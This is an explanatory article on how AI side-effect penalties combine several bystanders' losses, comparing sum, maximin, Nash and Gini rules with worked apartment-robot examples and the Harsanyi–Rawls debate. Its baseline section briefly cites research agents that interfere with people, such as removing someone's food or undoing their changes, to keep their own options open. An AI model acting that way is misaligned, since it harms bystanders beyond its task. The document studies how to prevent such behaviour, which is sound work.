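# Sum, Maximin, Nash and Gini Rules for Combining Bystanders' Losses in AI Side-Effect Penalties

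## Considerate agents and the step where bystanders' losses are combined

A side-effect penalty is a term that designers add to an AI agent's reward so that the agent avoids damage its task description doesn't mention. The agent might be a robot that delivers parcels in an apartment building, or a program that books meeting rooms for a manager. Its choices can leave other people who share the space or the calendar worse off. The acting agent is the system in training, and its bystanders are the people or other agents it affects but does not control.

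With one bystander, the penalty can grow with that person's loss, but with several, the designer has to combine their losses into one number, because a standard learning algorithm maximizes one number. The function that combines them, called the aggregation rule, determines whether the agent will impose a heavy loss on one person to spare several others a small one. Economists have long studied such functions, which they call social welfare functions. The main candidates for side-effect penalties come from that work: the sum, maximin, leximin, the Nash product and the generalized Gini rule.

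### States, policies and value functions

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A terminal state is one that the agent can never leave and in which it earns nothing more.

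A policy is a rule for choosing actions: for each state, it gives an action or a probability for each action. The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the total reward someone can expect from there onward:

V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until a task is done, and γ is 1. The value of a state is then minus the expected number of steps remaining, so a state seven steps from the finish has value −7. Most of the experiments below use this convention.

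The definition of a value function applies to anyone with goals and some way of pursuing them, though textbooks usually use it for the agent in training. If the robot blocks the lift in the apartment building, a resident's value falls, and the size of the fall measures the harm to her without anyone having to write "do not block the lift" into the task.

### Side effects, and whom they affect

The standard toy example of a side effect is a robot that breaks a vase on the shortest path between two points because its designer rewarded speed and did not penalize breaking the vase. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues write in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* that an incomplete objective potentially allows an agent "to make undesirable changes to the world" while it achieves that objective. Better training on the same reward does not remove the problem, because the reward itself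 is incomplete.

Whether a change is undesirable depends on whom it affects. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no reason to avoid it, and a change that helps one person may hurt another. Alamdari and her coauthors therefore treat side effects as negative when they impede the future wellbeing or agency of others.

Harm of this kind can be common even when an assistant does its job well. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that moves boxes. They rewarded the assistant for increasing the user's empowerment, a measure of how strongly a person's actions determine which states come next. They compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, for example one that acts at random. Depending on the condition, the bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96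 percent of the generated environments. The rate varied a great deal with the assistant's objective even when the layouts stayed the same, and a more capable assistant did not always do more harm. Both findings suggest that the harm depends on the designer's choice of objective as well as the cramped layout of the grid. Yang and colleagues mention an objective that uses a weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, but set it aside as a different problem.

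An early attempt to put another's interests into the reward came from Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*. Their agent estimates the other's value by imagining that the two have swapped places, and then maximizes a weighted average:

β × own value + (1 − β) × estimated value of the other

Bussmann and colleagues call β the selfishness parameter. In one test, a robot shared a room with a cat that wandered at random, and either could harm the other in a collision. Robots with a high β harmed the cat more often, which also made the room safer for them because the cat was the only danger in it. Robots with a lower β learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat. The method handles one other agent at a time, and the paper leaves the case of several others to future work.

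### The considerate agent's reward

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, take up the case of many others. In their set-up a single acting agent learns, and everyone else follows a fixed policy and acts only after the acting agent has finished. Think of students who use a shared kitchen one after another. The acting agent does not know exactly what the others want, so it works with a finite set of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). Its reward R for moving from state s to state s′ by action a is:

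R(s, a, s′) = α₁·r₁(s, a, s′), if s′ is not terminal

R(s, a, s′) = α₁·r₁(s, a, s′) + γ·α₂·F(s′), if s′ is terminal

Here r₁ is the ordinary task reward. The term F is added once, at the end, and combines the others' values in the state the acting agent leaves behind into one number. The multipliers α₁ and α₂ are the "caring coefficients". The agent pursues only its original task and ignores everyone else when α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, and it ignores its own task reward when α₁ = 0.

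Alamdari and colleagues propose three versions of F, where s₀ is the initial state:

- Expected value: F(s′) = Σ P(V)·V(s′), summed over all the value functions in the set.
- Worst case: F(s′) = the smallest V(s′) among the value functions with positive probability.
- Penalized negative change: F(s′) = Σ P(V)·min(V(s′), V(s₀)).

The expected-value and worst-case versions can reward the agent for helping others as well as for not hurting them. The negative-change version caps each value at its starting level, so the agent gets no reward for improvements.

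The caring coefficient sets how much weight the agent gives to other people's losses relative to its own. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same work, includes an experiment in which two agents act at the same time and the acting agent receives α₂ times the other's reward as it goes along. Both need the same key to make a box. If the acting agent keeps the key, it scores −24 and the other scores −123. If it returns the key, the scores are −25 and −33, so it gives up 1 point and the other gains 90. It therefore starts returning the key at α₂ = 1/90, or about 0.011. Above α₂ = 1, it lets the other agent use the key first, and the scores become −33 and −25. This moves 8 points from the acting agent to the other and leaves the total at −58.

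An experiment by Alamdari and colleagues in a simulated kitchen gives some evidence that it matters whose value function goes into F. They set both coefficients to 1 and used the expected-value version. An agent with only the task reward leaves the fridge open, so the remaining food spoils and the next cook cannot make a meal. The considerate agent takes one extra step to close the door. When the next cook has a peanut allergy, the considerate agent uses two steps to disinfect the kitchen. A comparison agent, modelled on earlier work by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, values only what it could still do itself afterwards. It has no allergy, so it uses one step for ordinary cleaning, and the allergic cook still cannot use the kitchen.

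Each of these tests has exactly one other agent whose value matters, so F has nothing to combine, although the coefficient still affects the results.

### The doll experiment

In the experiment with several other agents, six agents share a grid, and each has its own entry point. They enter one at a time, and each aims to play with a doll, leave it somewhere on the grid for the next agent, and exit where it entered. Each step gives a reward of −1. Nothing else lowers the reward, so an agent's value is higher the shorter its trip to the doll and back. Agent 1 is the acting agent, with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 10, and the set of value functions contains each agent's optimal value function with equal probability.

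In the preprint, the grid is deterministic and the agents learn by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. The other agents trained first, for 900,000 steps in total, which fixed their policies and supplied the value functions. The acting agent then trained for 200,000 steps under each version of the reward. The researchers repeated every experiment ten times.

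Only the auxiliary term changed between versions, and so did the place where agent 1 left the doll:

| Reward for agent 1 | Where the doll ends up |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | Agent 1 walks out with it |
| Agent 1's own future value (Krakovna-style) | At agent 1's own entry point |
| Expected value | As close as possible to the majority of the agents |
| Worst case | Where the distance to the furthest agent is smallest |
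| Penalized negative change | Where it was at the start |

The expected-value version counts a saved step the same whoever saves it, so the doll goes where it saves the most steps in total, which is near the cluster. An agent far from the cluster has a long walk, but the others' savings outweigh it. In the worst-case version, only the longest trip enters the reward, so moving the doll closer to the cluster raises the reward only if it also shortens the trip of the agent furthest away. The negative-change version does not count gains, and any move away from the starting place makes things worse for agent 6, so the best policy is to leave the doll where it is.

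The versions also differ in how many extra steps agent 1 should take to help others, even though α₂ is 10 throughout. In the expected-value version, with six equally likely value functions, a step saved for one agent is worth 10/6, or about 1.7, of agent 1's own steps. In the worst-case version, a step saved for the furthest agent is worth 10, and a step saved for anyone else is worth nothing. Replacing one F with another while keeping the coefficient therefore changes both how the losses are combined and how much they count against agent 1's own steps. In this layout, the placements do not seem to depend on the exact coefficient, since Alamdari and colleagues obtained the same ones in their workshop paper with α₂ = 5.

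This is an illustration on one hand-built map. It shows that changing F alone can change which agents benefit, but it cannot show which F is better. It includes the doll's final location but no figures for what each agent gained or lost. The three versions also differ in more than their aggregation rule. The expected-value and worst-case versions combine the entries differently, but the negative-change version averages them just as the expected-value version does and differs from it only in its cap at the starting level, which concerns the baseline rather than aggregation.

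Researchers in the same line of work have begun to consider other rules. The preprint defines a reward that depends on the agent who would be worst off, but does not test it. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) also suggest using the generalized Gini rule, which would give larger caring coefficients to agents or groups with lower expected returns. The paper recounts results from 2022 and contains no experiment with the Gini rule.

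*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a penalty that averages all the negative changes an action causes, which is the sum rule up to a constant. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead combines the power of many humans into one quantity that favors the less powerful. Its axioms require that a transfer of power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total, and that a person's weight falls to zero as their power grows without limit.

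### The rules as formulas

Let there be n bystanders. Write uᵢ for the welfare level of bystander i, meaning that person's value in the state the acting agent leaves behind, and bᵢ for the baseline value. The loss is the shortfall, if there is one:

ℓᵢ = max(0, bᵢ − uᵢ)

Most of the rules can take either levels or losses as their entries. For levels more is better, and for losses less is better.

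The sum rule adds the entries, with weights if the designer wants them:

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ for levels, or w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ for losses

If the weights are equal and nobody ends up above the baseline, the two forms rank outcomes identically, because total level and total loss add up to a constant. Economists call the rule utilitarian.

Maximin ranks outcomes by the worst-off bystander alone:

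min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

Maximin's counterpart for losses is to minimize the largest loss, max(ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓₙ). Papers often call maximin egalitarian, or Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice gives priority to the worst-off members of society.

Leximin is maximin with a tie-breaking rule. It compares the lowest level in each list, then the second lowest if those are equal, and so on. Maximin ranks (20, 30, 45) and (20, 50, 50) equally because the minimum is 20 in both. Leximin ranks (20, 50, 50) higher because its second-lowest level is 50 rather than 30.

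The Nash product multiplies levels, each measured above a disagreement point dᵢ:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

Each person's disagreement point is the level that counts as zero for them, and the Nash formula makes sense only when everyone is above their own. The term comes from John Nash's work on bargaining, where it means what each side gets if the talks fail. The rule multiplies people's amounts above their disagreement points, so it responds to proportional changes, and doubling one person's amount exactly offsets halving another's.

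The generalized Gini rule goes back to Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, and economists first used it to measure income inequality. Sort the levels so that u₍₁₎ is the lowest and u₍ₙ₎ the highest, and compute:

w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) use this form in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, with weights that add up to 1. It looks like a weighted sum, but the weights belong to ranks rather than to named people. Whoever is worst off receives the largest weight, and if two people swap ranks, they also swap weights.

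These rules are closely related. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) treat the average, the geometric mean and the minimum as power means, which differ only in the value of one exponent. The geometric mean ranks outcomes as the Nash product does when every disagreement point is zero. They also warn that a small change in the exponent can sometimes lead to a dramatically different policy.

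### Three bystanders and four plans

A small example shows how the rules disagree. A delivery robot works in a building where Ana, Ben and Cleo live. Ana and Ben each have a baseline value of 50, and Cleo has 20. The robot has four plans that are equally good for its own task, so only the bystanders' term can decide between them. Assume for now that one point means the same for each person and that the disagreement point is zero for everyone.

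| Plan | Levels (Ana, Ben, Cleo) | Losses (Ana, Ben, Cleo) | Summed loss | Largest loss | Lowest level | Product of levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 50, 50, 10 | 0, 0, 10 | **10** | 10 | 10 | 25,000 |
| P2 | 45, 45, 16 | 5, 5, 4 | 14 | **5** | 16 | 32,400 |
| P3 | 30, 45, 20 | 20, 5, 0 | 25 | 20 | **20** | 27,000 |
| P4 | 50, 40, 17 | 0, 10, 3 | 13 | 10 | 17 | **34,000** |

The figure in bold is the best in its column, and each column has a different winner.

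P1 has the smallest summed loss, at 10 points. Cleo bears all of it and loses half of what she had, but the sum does not depend on how the loss is distributed. P4 comes second with 13.

P4 has the highest Nash product. Compared with P1, it multiplies Cleo's level by 1.7 (from 10 to 17) and Ben's by 0.8 (from 50 to 40). The product is therefore 1.36 times as large, even though Ben loses 10 points and Cleo gains only 7.

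None of the lowest levels tie, so leximin agrees with maximin and picks P3. What the generalized Gini rule picks depends on its weights.

The three versions of F from the considerate-agent papers cover only part of this range. Suppose each resident has one value function and the three functions are equally likely. The expected-value version then averages the levels and gives 36.7 for P1, 35.7 for P4, 35.3 for P2 and 31.7 for P3, so the robot follows P1. The negative-change version gives the same numbers because no plan lifts anyone above the baseline. The worst-case version leads to P3, so none of the three versions leads the robot to P2 or P4.

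Looking only at the worst entry can select either P2 or P3, which treat Ana very differently. Applied to losses, the rule selects P2, because its largest loss is 5 points, smaller than under any other plan. Everyone loses something under P2, including Cleo, who loses 4 points. Applied to levels, the rule selects P3, because Cleo has the lowest level under every plan and only P3 keeps her at 20. Ana loses 20 points under P3, twice the largest loss that any other plan imposes on anyone.

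## Separating one bystander's possible goals from different bystanders

The four plans give each resident a single level, as though the robot knew exactly what Ana, Ben and Cleo want. Usually it won't know, and several of its candidate value functions may represent possible goals of the same person. Before choosing an aggregation rule, the designer has to decide whether each entry in the list is a person or a candidate value function.

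### What the set of value functions stands for

In the 2022 version of the considerate agent's reward, Alamdari and colleagues allow each value function in the set to correspond to a different agent, the whole set to describe one agent, "or anything in between". If the set describes one person, P(V) is the probability that V is what she wants, but if it describes several people who all exist, P(V) is the weight given to one person's interests. The six equal probabilities in the doll experiment are weights, because all six agents come to play with the doll.

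Suppose an agent can bring about outcome A, worth 10 under goal X and 0 under goal Y, or outcome B, worth 6 under either. If one person has goal X with probability 0.9 and goal Y with probability 0.1, A has an expected value of 9, so choosing it over B is a reasonable gamble on her behalf. If X and Y are instead the goals of two different people, weighted 0.9 and 0.1, the arithmetic is the same and A is chosen again, but the person with goal Y is certain to get nothing. Equal weights would lead to B here, because A would average only 5. But if A were worth 13 to the person with goal X, it would average 6.5 and be chosen even with equal weights.

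One of Alamdari and colleagues' experiments falls between these readings. Five other agents may want to collect a package from a mail room, and the acting agent must leave the key in one of three places without knowing which of them will come. With a caring coefficient of 1, it chooses the nearest place, which two of the five can reach. With a coefficient of 5, it chooses a room that four can reach, and with 25, it chooses the common area, which all five can reach. At the middle setting, the next user has an 80 percent chance of getting in, but the agent without access is always agent E, so if all five came on different days, E would never get in.

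The worst-case version of the reward has the opposite fault when the set describes one person. It takes the minimum over every value function with positive probability, so A scores 0 and B scores 6, whether goal Y has a probability of 0.1 or one in a million. If the designer deletes Y from the set, A scores 10 and B still scores 6, so the agent's behaviour depends on whether the designer listed an improbable goal.

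In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) raises this objection against maximin in general. He imagines a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job in the city and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin forbids it, however unlikely the crash and however attractive the job, just as it would forbid crossing a street.

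This is an objection to maximin as a way of handling uncertainty. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, says that maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty and maximin as a standard of fair distribution are "two very different things", and defends the standard of distribution on separate grounds. A designer can likewise reject maximin for handling uncertainty about one bystander's goals and still use it to combine losses across bystanders.

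### Averaging within each person first

Alamdari and colleagues also give a formulation that keeps the two apart. Each agent i has its own set of possible value functions, and Vᵢⱼ is the j-th of them. The calculation then has two stages:

uᵢ = Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ)·Vᵢⱼ(s′), the average over person i's possible goals

F(s′) = G(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ), where G is the aggregation rule across people

In their version, G is a weighted sum with a separate caring coefficient for each agent, and in their untested worst-off variant, G is maximin.

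The paper illustrates the separate coefficients with a garden that lies on the shortest path to an exit. The garden's owner, agent 2, loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. With a coefficient of 0 for agent 2, the acting agent cuts through the garden, and with 1 it walks around. With 10, it loses 50 points to build a fence, which forces agent 3 to take the longer path too. Every agent in this and the paper's other experiments has one known goal, so the inner average has not been tested separately.

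For a weighted sum, the separation makes no difference as long as the weights carry over:

Σᵢ wᵢ·Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ)·Vᵢⱼ = Σᵢ Σⱼ (wᵢ·P(Vᵢⱼ))·Vᵢⱼ

A flat list of all the value functions, each weighted by the person's weight times the goal's probability, gives exactly the same number as the two-stage calculation. That may be why the ambiguity does little harm in the expected-value version. Under maximin, the two methods can give different numbers.

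Suppose the robot in the apartment building is unsure what Cleo needs. With probability 0.9 she needs the lift, and with probability 0.1 she needs the bicycle ramp. Plan P3 keeps the lift free but stacks parcels on the ramp, while the other plans affect her equally in both cases. Her average level across the two cases is the same under each plan as in the original example.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Cleo, lift (0.9) | Cleo, ramp (0.1) | Cleo's average | Lowest level by person | Lowest entry in flat list |
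|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| P2 | 45 | 45 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| P3 | 30 | 45 | 22 | 2 | 20 | **20** | 2 |
| P4 | 50 | 40 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | **17** |

Two-stage maximin picks P3, and maximin over the flat list picks P4. There may be good reasons to prefer P4, under which Ana is 20 points better off. But maximin over the flat list picks it to guard against the unlikely case in which Cleo needs the ramp. That is a poor reason, because P4 lowers Cleo's own expected level from 20 to 17.

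A robot that averages can still take rare disasters into account. If a blocked ramp would be a disaster for Cleo, her value function should give it a value far below the 2 in the table. That value would have to fall to −28 before her average under P3 dropped to 17 and P3 and P4 tied.

The two-stage method can also overstate how well the worst-off person will do when people's unknown goals are linked. Suppose exactly one of Ana and Ben needs the lift tonight, with equal chances, and blocking it leaves that person at 0 and the other at 50. Each averages 25, so the lowest average is 25, although one of them is sure to end up at 0. A designer can avoid this by applying the fairness rule in each possible case and then averaging the results, which gives 0 here. In Cleo's example, both orders of calculation give 20 for P3 because she is the worst off in either case.

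### Harsanyi's case for treating them alike

Harsanyi would not accept that persons need a stage of their own. In his model, someone judges two social systems without knowing which position they would occupy in either. They assume the same probability, 1/n, of taking the place of each of the n members, and they choose the system with the higher expected utility. That expectation is

(1/n)·u₁ + (1/n)·u₂ + … + (1/n)·uₙ

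which is the average utility of the members. Not knowing who one will be then gets the same treatment as any other uncertainty. In the two-person example, such a chooser prefers (6, 6) to (10, 0), by 6 to 5, and prefers (13, 0) to (6, 6). The possibility of ending up with nothing counts as a one-in-two risk that a large enough prize can outweigh.

Rawls objected to using probabilities that rest on no evidence. Harsanyi replies with the example of a person offered a choice between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses. Refusing both would be foolish, and by choosing one, the person implicitly assigns its outcome a probability of at least one half. By the same reasoning, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst position had a probability of one, or nearly one, and Harsanyi sees no justification for a probability that high.

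He also interprets the equal chances without assuming ignorance, as an expression of the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight from the start. An AI designer would need this interpretation because everyone in the building already knows who they are, even though a delivery robot may be unsure what Cleo wants.

### Rawls and the separateness of persons

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, the 1971 book that Harsanyi was criticizing, Rawls (1999) accepts part of this argument. He agrees that choosers who have no aversion to risk and treat unknown chances as equal would arrive at average utility. But he denies that they should treat the chances as equal, because they have no evidence for it and would have to justify the gamble to their descendants, who are also bound by the choice. He also concedes that with strong enough risk aversion, average utility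 would come close to his own principle in practice.

Rawls's deeper objection, which does not depend on probabilities, is that utilitarianism extends one person's reasoning to a whole society. A person may reasonably accept pain now for a greater benefit later. Rawls quotes the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who openly applies the same reasoning across people. Smart asks why, if it is rational to visit the dentist to prevent a toothache, it is not rational to choose a similar pain for Jones when nothing else will spare Robinson a toothache. But Jones would then suffer for Robinson's benefit, and Rawls concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

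The two stages differ in the same way. When the robot averages over Cleo's possible goals, she has both the chance of a gain and the risk of a loss, but when it averages over Ana and Cleo, one of them may gain while the other loses.

Rawls borrows a thought experiment from Thomas Nagel in which someone knows that he will split into many people, each with a separate life and separate memories. Chance plays no part, because he will become all of them. If one of them gets nothing, he can't treat that as a risk worth taking for the chance of a better life. Rawls thinks the utilitarian sum is no longer the natural choice here, but he admits it is unclear what the person would choose. The argument therefore supports a separate stage for combining losses across persons more firmly than it supports any one rule at that stage.

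Moehler (2018) interprets Rawls's rejection of equal chances as a deliberate moral choice to protect the separateness of persons, and Harsanyi's acceptance of them as a commitment to impersonal social interest. On this reading, formal methods alone cannot settle the dispute. A designer who flattens the list under the sum rule has taken a moral position, even if it appears in the code as an ordinary expected value.

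The disagreement matters less in practice when gains and losses even out over time. Rawls discusses an argument by the economist F. Y. Edgeworth that maximizing the total on each of many occasions will probably also serve each person best in the long run. The argument holds only if decisions have small, roughly independent effects, and either people change places at random or some mechanism spreads the benefits evenly. Rawls thinks a society's main institutions fail these conditions, though he allows the argument some role in lesser questions of policy. A robot that briefly delays whoever happens to be in the corridor might meet these conditions, but one that follows P1 every day does not, because Cleo bears the whole loss each time.

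### A measure that rewards reliable goals

Averaging is one way to combine a person's possible goals. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham use another in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their robot forms no beliefs about what a person actually wants. It considers a wide set of goals she might have and calculates her capability C for each, roughly the probability that she attains it, with a discount for delay. Her individual power, in bits, is

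I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …), with ζ greater than 1

The exponent ζ makes the function inside the sum convex, so raising a capability from 0.5 to 1 adds more than raising it from 0 to 0.5. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) compares a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with one who can choose between two coin tosses. The certain outcomes contribute 1 + 1 = 2. The coin tosses have four possible results, each attainable with probability one half, and contribute 4 × (1/2)^ζ, which is less than 2 whenever ζ > 1. With ζ = 2 the coin tosses contribute 1, so the first person has one bit of power and the second has none.

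They favour ζ = 2 for symmetry. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes with certainty has log₂ k bits, while a person who faces k equally likely outcomes whatever she does has (1 − ζ)·log₂ k bits. They treat these two cases as opposite extremes, and only ζ = 2 places them equally far from zero on opposite sides.

The exponent ζ also affects how many options the robot offers. People choose less reliably when they have many options, and the best number to offer in the model is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. For β = 2, that is about six options with ζ = 2 and three with ζ = 3.

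The earlier choice between (10, 0) and (6, 6) becomes (1, 0) or (0.6, 0.6) when rescaled to capabilities. With ζ = 2, the sums are 1 and 0.72, so the convex measure ranks (1, 0) higher, where one goal is certain and the other impossible. An average with equal probabilities ranks (0.6, 0.6) higher. The convex measure suits a person who can choose and change her goals and who benefits from options she can rely on. It is harder to defend when she already has a fixed goal that the robot doesn't know, because the robot may have made that goal impossible.

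Applied across people, the same convex curve would favour giving one person certainty of reaching a goal and another no chance. Heitzig and Potham instead use a concave function across people, so their method requires information about which possible goals belong to which person.

### Splitting one person into two entries

A designer can check whether an implementation treats one bystander's possible goals as separate bystanders by splitting one bystander into two entries and seeing whether the robot's behaviour changes. The simplest test copies Cleo's value function and gives each copy a probability of 0.5. This changes nothing about Cleo, and the two-stage method gives her the same level as before. A flat list with equal weight for every entry counts her twice. P1's total rises from 110 to 120 and P4's from 107 to 124, so the robot switches from P1 to P4.

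Maximin over a flat list passes this version because a copy cannot lower the minimum. The designer should therefore also try two different goals that keep the average the same, such as the 22 and 2 in the table, which switch maximin from P3 to P4.

Heitzig and Potham's measure fails the copying test. A person with one goal that she can certainly attain has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of power, but listing that goal twice gives her log₂ 2 = 1 bit. They acknowledge that having many more variations of some goals than of others can distort the results. To fix this, they consider treating each state in the robot's model of the world as one goal, but the number of goals then depends on how finely the model divides the world. They also suggest replacing the plain sum with an expected value over the person's probable goals. That version would pass the test, since the two copies would share the original goal's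 probability.

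## Measuring losses from a baseline or levels of welfare

Once each entry stands for one person, the designer has to decide whether it measures that person's level of welfare when the robot has finished or their loss from some baseline. The choice makes no difference under some aggregation rules, but under others it changes whom the robot protects.

### When losses and levels disagree

The sum rule ranks the four plans the same way on either measure, because each plan's total level and total loss add up to the baseline total of 120.

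Under maximin, who counts as worst off can depend on whether we measure losses from a baseline or levels of welfare. The answers can differ here because Cleo starts at 20 and the others at 50. If everyone had the same baseline and nobody gained, whoever lost most would also end lowest.

Minimizing the largest loss picks P2 and protects whoever the robot hurts most, however well off that person is. Maximizing the lowest welfare level picks P3, which protects whoever ends up worst off, possibly for reasons unrelated to the robot. For example, Cleo's welfare may be low because of a bad knee and a top-floor flat.

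Rules that use levels can also miss harm. Suppose one plan leaves the residents at their baseline of (50, 50, 20) and another leaves them at (21, 50, 20). The lowest level is 20 in both, so maximin ranks the plans equally, though the second costs Ana 29 points. Leximin would rank the second plan lower, but it would miss the harm in a plan that swaps Ben's and Cleo's levels to give (50, 20, 50). Any rule that ignores who has which level rates this swap as highly as the baseline, because the three numbers are the same. A penalty meant to prevent side effects should presumably count Ben's loss of 30 points, and it will if Cleo's gain of 30 does not cancel it.

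### Gains that cancel losses

Truncation, using the formula max(0, bᵢ − uᵢ), prevents such cancelling by counting every gain as a loss of zero. Under a plan that leads to (60, 50, 10), Ana gains 10 points and Cleo loses 10. Without truncation, the net loss is −10 + 0 + 10 = 0, so the sum rule treats the plan as harmless. With truncation, the total loss is 10, the same as under P1.

The negative-change version of F uses the same device, because

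min(V(s′), V(s₀)) = V(s₀) − max(0, V(s₀) − V(s′))

F is therefore the average baseline value minus the average truncated loss. For the plan (60, 50, 10), with the three residents weighted equally, the expected-value version gives 40, which is the baseline average, and the negative-change version gives 36.7.

Truncation leaves the agent with no reason to help anyone. In one of the kitchen tests by Alamdari and colleagues, the next cook wants to bake cookies. An agent trained with the expected-value version uses one step to turn on the oven, which saves the next cook two. Under the negative-change version, it would get no reward for this and would leave the oven off. That seems acceptable for a penalty meant to prevent damage, and an agent with no reward for improving people's lives also has less reason to meddle in them. A designer who wants some help can count gains at a reduced weight. At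 half weight, the plan (60, 50, 10) would have a loss of 10 − 5 = 5.

Truncation also makes the order of calculation matter when the robot is unsure what someone wants. If P3 gives Cleo 22 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, and her baseline is 20 either way, averaging first gives a loss of 0. Truncating first gives 0.1 × 18 = 1.8, because the likely gain of 2 no longer offsets the unlikely loss of 18. Truncating first never gives a smaller loss than averaging first. It suits a designer who thinks the robot should not gamble with Cleo's interests even at fair odds.

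### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. Its drawback, as *Low impact agency* (2023) explains, is that it gives the agent an incentive to interfere by reversing changes other people make.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, dealt with this problem in an agent that earns extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks later. If a person is about to eat some food, tasks that involve the food will soon be impossible, so the agent has an incentive to take it away. Their remedy is a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, which they run from the start for as many steps as the agent has taken. The agent then gets credit for a future task only as far as the task would also have been achievable under the baseline policy. In a deterministic environment, the credit for task i is

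min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s*))

where s is the agent's current state and s* is the state that the baseline policy would have reached by now. This is the truncation in the negative-change version of F, with the starting state replaced by what would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues proved that in deterministic environments no policy earns more of this extra reward than the baseline policy itself, so the agent has no reason to interfere for its sake. In their gridworld sushi restaurant, the agent without a baseline policy interfered with a dish on its way to a customer, and the agent with one did not.

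When several people's losses are combined into one number, the choice of baseline can also change which plan ranks best. Suppose the heating in Ana's flat fails while the robot is working, and she loses 15 points as a result under every plan.

| Plan | Levels (Ana, Ben, Cleo) | Losses from the initial state | Losses from inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 35, 50, 10 | 15, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 10 |
| P2 | 30, 45, 16 | 20, 5, 4 | 5, 5, 4 |
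| P3 | 15, 45, 20 | 35, 5, 0 | 20, 5, 0 |
| P4 | 35, 40, 17 | 15, 10, 3 | 0, 10, 3 |

The sum rule picks P1 with either baseline, because the failure adds 15 to every total. Minimizing the largest loss still picks P2 if the robot compares with inaction. If it compares with the initial state, P1 and P4 tie at 15, because Ana's broken heating is the largest loss under both. The robot can then take half of what Cleo has without increasing its penalty.

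A windfall can also cause the sum rule to miss a loss. If a building upgrade raises everyone by 10 points, P1 leads to (60, 60, 20). Cleo would have had 30 without the robot, but nobody has lost anything relative to the initial state.

The inaction baseline has its own drawback, called offsetting. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes an agent that takes a vase off a conveyor belt and then puts it back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The agent does this only if it is penalized for taking the vase off. A truncated loss in bystanders' values would not penalize it unless someone was worse off with the vase intact. Some offsetting is desirable, such as when a robot that has blocked a lift unblocks it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) distinguishes desirable from undesirable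 offsetting, and also warns that doing nothing is not always safe. For example, a robot carrying a wardrobe downstairs should not simply stop halfway.

A third option compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* uses this stepwise baseline, which penalizes the agent for each effect only once. However, it can also leave delayed harm unpenalized. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the agent has no incentive to close the door.

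Measuring losses step by step also causes a problem for rules based on the worst-off person. Suppose a robot takes one point from somebody at each of ten steps. It could take all ten points from Cleo, or one point from each of ten people. The largest loss at each step is 1 in both cases, so a penalty that adds up these largest losses is 10 either way. To tell the cases apart, the designer has to add up each person's losses over time before applying the rule across people.

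### Formal definitions of harm to one person

Subtracting a welfare level from a baseline measures harm only roughly, and causation researchers have tried to define harm more exactly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) sorts their definitions into two groups. Under counterfactual definitions, a decision harms someone if she would have been better off without it, and under causal definitions, it harms her if it causes her harm.

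Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, take the counterfactual approach. The designer names a default action ā, such as giving no treatment. If the agent takes action a and outcome y follows, the harm is

h = Σ P(y* | a, y)·max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)), summed over the possible outcomes y*

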